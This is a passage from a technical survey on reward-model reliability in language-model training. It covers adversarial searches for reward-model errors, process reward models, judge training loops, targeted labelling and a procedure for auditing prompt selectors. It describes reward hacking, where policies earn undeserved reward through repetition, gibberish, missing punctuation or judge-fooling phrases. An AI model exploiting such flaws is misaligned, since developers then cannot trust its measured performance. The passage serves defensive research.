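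*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for four language models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Its selection rule first takes the prompts on which the policy is least certain what to write, then takes the pairs of responses to those prompts with the largest gap in implicit reward, a score that DPO derives from the policy itself. A judge model labels the pairs, and the policy trains on them. The rule did not consistently improve win rate over choosing pairs at random, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

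Active selection did help in one fragile setting. When Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness on random pairs, some runs collapsed, and accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 10 to 12 points with two of the judges. With active selection, accuracy barely changed. However, the labels trained the policy directly, so this experiment doesn't show whether active selection repairs a reward model.

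*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends pairs the reward model is uncertain about to a stronger model during training and uses the stronger model's verdicts to compute advantages. The paper describes retraining the reward model on those verdicts as a natural next step.

### Training a policy to find mistakes

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search for confident mistakes directly. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an adversarial policy against two reward models, with scores R₁ from the model under attack and R₂ from the other. The adversary earns

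R₁ − λR₂, if R₁ is above the average for ordinary responses to the prompt

R₁ − C, otherwise

The weight λ is between 8 and 12, and the constant C always makes the second case worse than the first. The adversary therefore does best with responses that the first model scores above average and the second model scores very low.

Adv-RM keeps the responses with unusually high disagreement and pairs each with an ordinary response that the first model scores above average. It labels the ordinary response as better without asking anyone. The developer adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, retrains the reward model from scratch and attacks it again. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked.

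Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters. Human annotators agreed that the adversarial response was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases for the three models. One model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. The lower agreement rates suggest that automatic labels would sometimes be wrong.

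To measure the effect on later training, they repaired smaller reward models with 8 billion parameters and trained policies against them. The policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In a test with a gold reward model, though, the highest true reward rose only slightly, so the repair mainly delayed overoptimization. It also tripled the total compute, from 224 to 672 GPU hours. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policy worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar.

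In their measurements, disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with the gold score on ordinary responses (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 on adversarial responses. Extreme disagreement is thus a good sign that a response is bad, but a selector that ranks everyday prompts by moderate disagreement may find few errors.

Adv-RM searches over responses to a fixed set of prompts. This is probably enough to find a weakness like missing punctuation, which can occur in a response to any prompt, but it may not find errors that appear only on unfamiliar topics. It also misses any response that both reward models overrate.

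### Searching over reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains one against a generator that rewrites correct steps. The generator gets 1 for a wrong step that the reward model accepts, 0 for a wrong step that it rejects, and −1 if the rewritten step is still correct. The reward model gets 1 for each right judgment and −1 for each wrong one. Half of its training examples are correct steps, and the other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the reward model doesn't forget old mistakes.

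The labels come from a program that compares the wording, names, numbers and order of operations in each rewritten step with those in a reference solution. This keeps the reward model from grading itself, but the program could reject a valid step that looks different from the reference.

Juneja and colleagues report that using the new reward model to guide four larger language models on five mathematics benchmarks gave an average gain of 3.4 points over the strongest earlier process reward model. A simple average of the individual scores gives a gain of 2.3. Training Gemma-3-12B with the new reward model raised its MATH-500 score from 76.8% to 86.8%, while rewarding only the final answer raised it to 80.0%. Juneja and colleagues don't report whether the policy learned to exploit the reward model. The reward model still missed some errors, such as applying a theorem whose conditions don't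 hold, possibly because the generator rarely produced such mistakes.

The generator in this method creates new wrong steps, but the problems themselves stay the same, as the prompts do in Adv-RM.

### Training the judge inside the loop

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, let the prompts change too. Their system trains a challenger, a solver and a judge in turn. The challenger earns

max(0, 1 − average judge score − repetition penalty)

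for each well-formed task, so it looks for varied tasks on which the solver scores badly. The solver maximizes its average judge score. Between these two stages, J-Zero samples a large pool of tasks and keeps those on which the judge's scores for the solver's responses have the largest standard deviation. This is selection by reward variance with a learned reward, the combination that could favour the judge's errors.

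The judge then trains on pairs of responses using the Bradley–Terry formula. J-Zero ranks each pair by how the responses were produced, because using the judge's own scores would reinforce its existing mistakes. In half of the pairs, the solver's answer counts as better than the challenger's, because only the solver has trained to answer. In the other half, an answer that the models assembled from solved subtasks counts as better than the solver's direct answer.

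Chu and colleagues compared this with a fixed judge, using Qwen3-4B-Base as the challenger and solver:

| Judge | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, fixed | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| 8 billion parameters, trained | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| 3 billion parameters, fixed | 52.1 | 19.6 |
| 3 billion parameters, trained | 52.6 | 22.3 |

With the larger judge, the two versions performed similarly for three rounds. The fixed-judge version then levelled off, while the updated-judge version kept improving through round ten. Updating the judge changes both the task selection and the solver's rewards, so the comparison doesn't show which change produced the gain.

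The inferred labels were often wrong at first. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the responses in every pair. In the first round, its judgments matched 87.9% of the labels that favoured the solver over the challenger, but only 21.1% of those that favoured the assembled answer. With equal numbers of each, the average was 54.5%, barely better than chance. Agreement on labels favouring the assembled answer passed 50% in round four and later reached 70–80%, while agreement on the others fell to about 66% as the tasks got harder.

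The judge's scores don't set its labels, which helps keep it from drifting. It also starts as an existing reward model trained on preference data, and each round changes it only slightly, with eight updates on 64 pairs each. These features limit how fast the judge can go wrong, but they don't correct a bias that the inferred labels share. If assembled answers are usually longer, for instance, the judge could learn to reward length.

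The judge showed no sign of such a bias on RM-Bench, an outside benchmark, where its accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over the ten rounds. The largest gain, from 85.1% to 89.9%, was on pairs in which the better response has the plainer style. But nothing in the loop would have stopped training if accuracy had fallen. A developer could check a small sample of pairs each round and leave out any kind of label that is wrong more than half the time. In J-Zero, this would have excluded the assembled answers for the first three rounds.

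### How much outside checking is enough?

Gupta and Joshi cite two experiments that measured how much access to correct answers a training run needs. In the first, correct labels for 20% of problems prevented a collapse when researchers targeted the problems, but not when they chose them at random. The original paper shows that the kind of targeting also matters.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained models on majority votes and replaced some of the votes with true answers. They first confirmed that wrong votes caused the collapse, because training stayed stable when they left those votes out. To find the most harmful ones, they compared the advantages from the true answer, A, with those from the vote, Ã:

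√(Σ (A_i − Ã_i)²)

This distance is zero when the vote is right. If four of ten rollouts agree on a wrong answer, three are right and three give scattered wrong answers, the distance is 5.5. If none of the ten is right, it is 3.2, because the true answer would give every rollout an advantage of zero. The distance is largest, at 6.3, when half of the rollouts are right and the other half agree on one wrong answer that wins the vote. R-Zero's challenger earns its highest reward for even splits like this, so its questions could be good candidates for labelling.

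The distance requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers to predict what they needed from the policy's internal state, the votes and the response lengths. Their method, CARE, keeps the votes that are most likely to be right, buys labels where it expects the largest distance, and drops the remaining problems. The average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 were:

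| True answers used | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% with the most varied answers | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20% with the largest actual distance | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE, 20% | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Overall, labelling the problems with the most varied answers worked no better than random labelling, likely because few answers are right when they are so scattered. Targeting by actual distance helped the two larger models, so the choice of problems matters.

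CARE's lead over random labelling also comes partly from dropping majority votes it classed as unreliable. The other methods given 20% of the true answers trained on majority votes for the remaining 80% of problems. In its best setting for the 4-billion-parameter model, CARE used majority votes for 25% of the problems and true answers for 20%, and dropped the other 55%. The other methods all improved when Wang and colleagues removed their majority votes, so some of the benefit attributed to targeted labels comes from not training on bad ones. On the smallest model, CARE with 40% of the true answers matched training on all of them.

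The second experiment is the earlier one by Egashira and colleagues. Using an accurate verifier on every tenth step turned plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required one on every second step. According to the paper, so little checking can be enough for a plateau because once every response contains the trick, only the accurate steps still change the policy. The policy then learns correctly but slowly. When the trick spoils the reasoning, as with "python", the accurate steps also have to counteract what the policy learns on the faulty ones.

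In a run of 500 steps with 256 rollouts each, accurate checks every tenth step cover 12,800 rollouts, and checks every second step cover 64,000. These figures come from an arithmetic task with an artificial fault, so they don't show how many checks are needed in general. Egashira and colleagues also didn't try to choose which prompts the accurate verifier scored. Concentrating its checks on prompts where the trick does the most damage might reduce the number needed.

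### Auditing a selector

A developer can test whether a selector favours unreliable rewards without a full training run:

1. Pause training and save the policy, the candidate prompts and the selector's choices.
2. Draw 200 prompts at random from those the selector chose and 200 from those it passed over.
3. Sample a new response to each prompt from the current policy, or two if the reward comes from a learned reward model, and record the measured rewards.
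4. Ask trusted graders to mark each response or compare each pair, without showing them the rewards or the selector's choices.
5. Compare the error rates of the two groups.

New responses are important because the old ones helped determine which prompts were selected. A prompt may have ranked highly only because the judge made an unusual mistake on one of its old responses. The graders need answer keys, stronger tests or relevant expertise. A second language model isn't enough, since Zhou's policy learned to fool judges that weren't used in its training.

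With 200 prompts per group, the audit has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 20%. Detecting a difference between 10% and 15% takes nearly 700 prompts per group. Extra labels should go to more prompts instead of more responses per prompt, because Xin found that verifier errors on the same prompt tend to occur together.

For a verifier, the developer should compare false positive and false negative rates separately. If a verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers and never rejects a correct one, its overall error rate is 15% on prompts that the policy solves half the time and 3% on prompts that it solves 90% of the time. The verifier could look less reliable on the selected prompts just because the policy makes more mistakes there. For a learned reward model, the main figure is the share of pairs that it ranks in the wrong order.

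The next step depends on what the errors have in common:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Few errors, no common pattern, similar rates in both groups | Continue training and repeat the audit later |
| Wrong answer keys or labels on individual prompts | Relabel those prompts |
| A phrase, format or shortcut that earns undeserved reward | Repair the verifier or retrain the reward model |
| Contradictory questions, or tasks that nobody can check | Drop those prompts |

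Relabelling individual prompts doesn't remove a shortcut that works on other prompts, so a repair needs examples both with and without the pattern the shortcut depends on. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the wrongly rewarded code. In another study, researchers retrained a judge on phrases that had fooled it. This prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused, but a new search still found phrases that the judge accepted 9–31% of the time. The developer should therefore test the repaired reward on new responses and keep some trusted labels out of retraining for that test.

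After the reward model is repaired, the selector has to score the candidate prompts again because their reward variance will have changed. Later audits should also include prompts that the selector has dropped, in case an exploit now dominates the policy's responses to them. To test whether the errors harmed the policy, the developer can train two copies of it on the same selected prompts, one with the original rewards and one with the repaired rewards, and compare their true performance.
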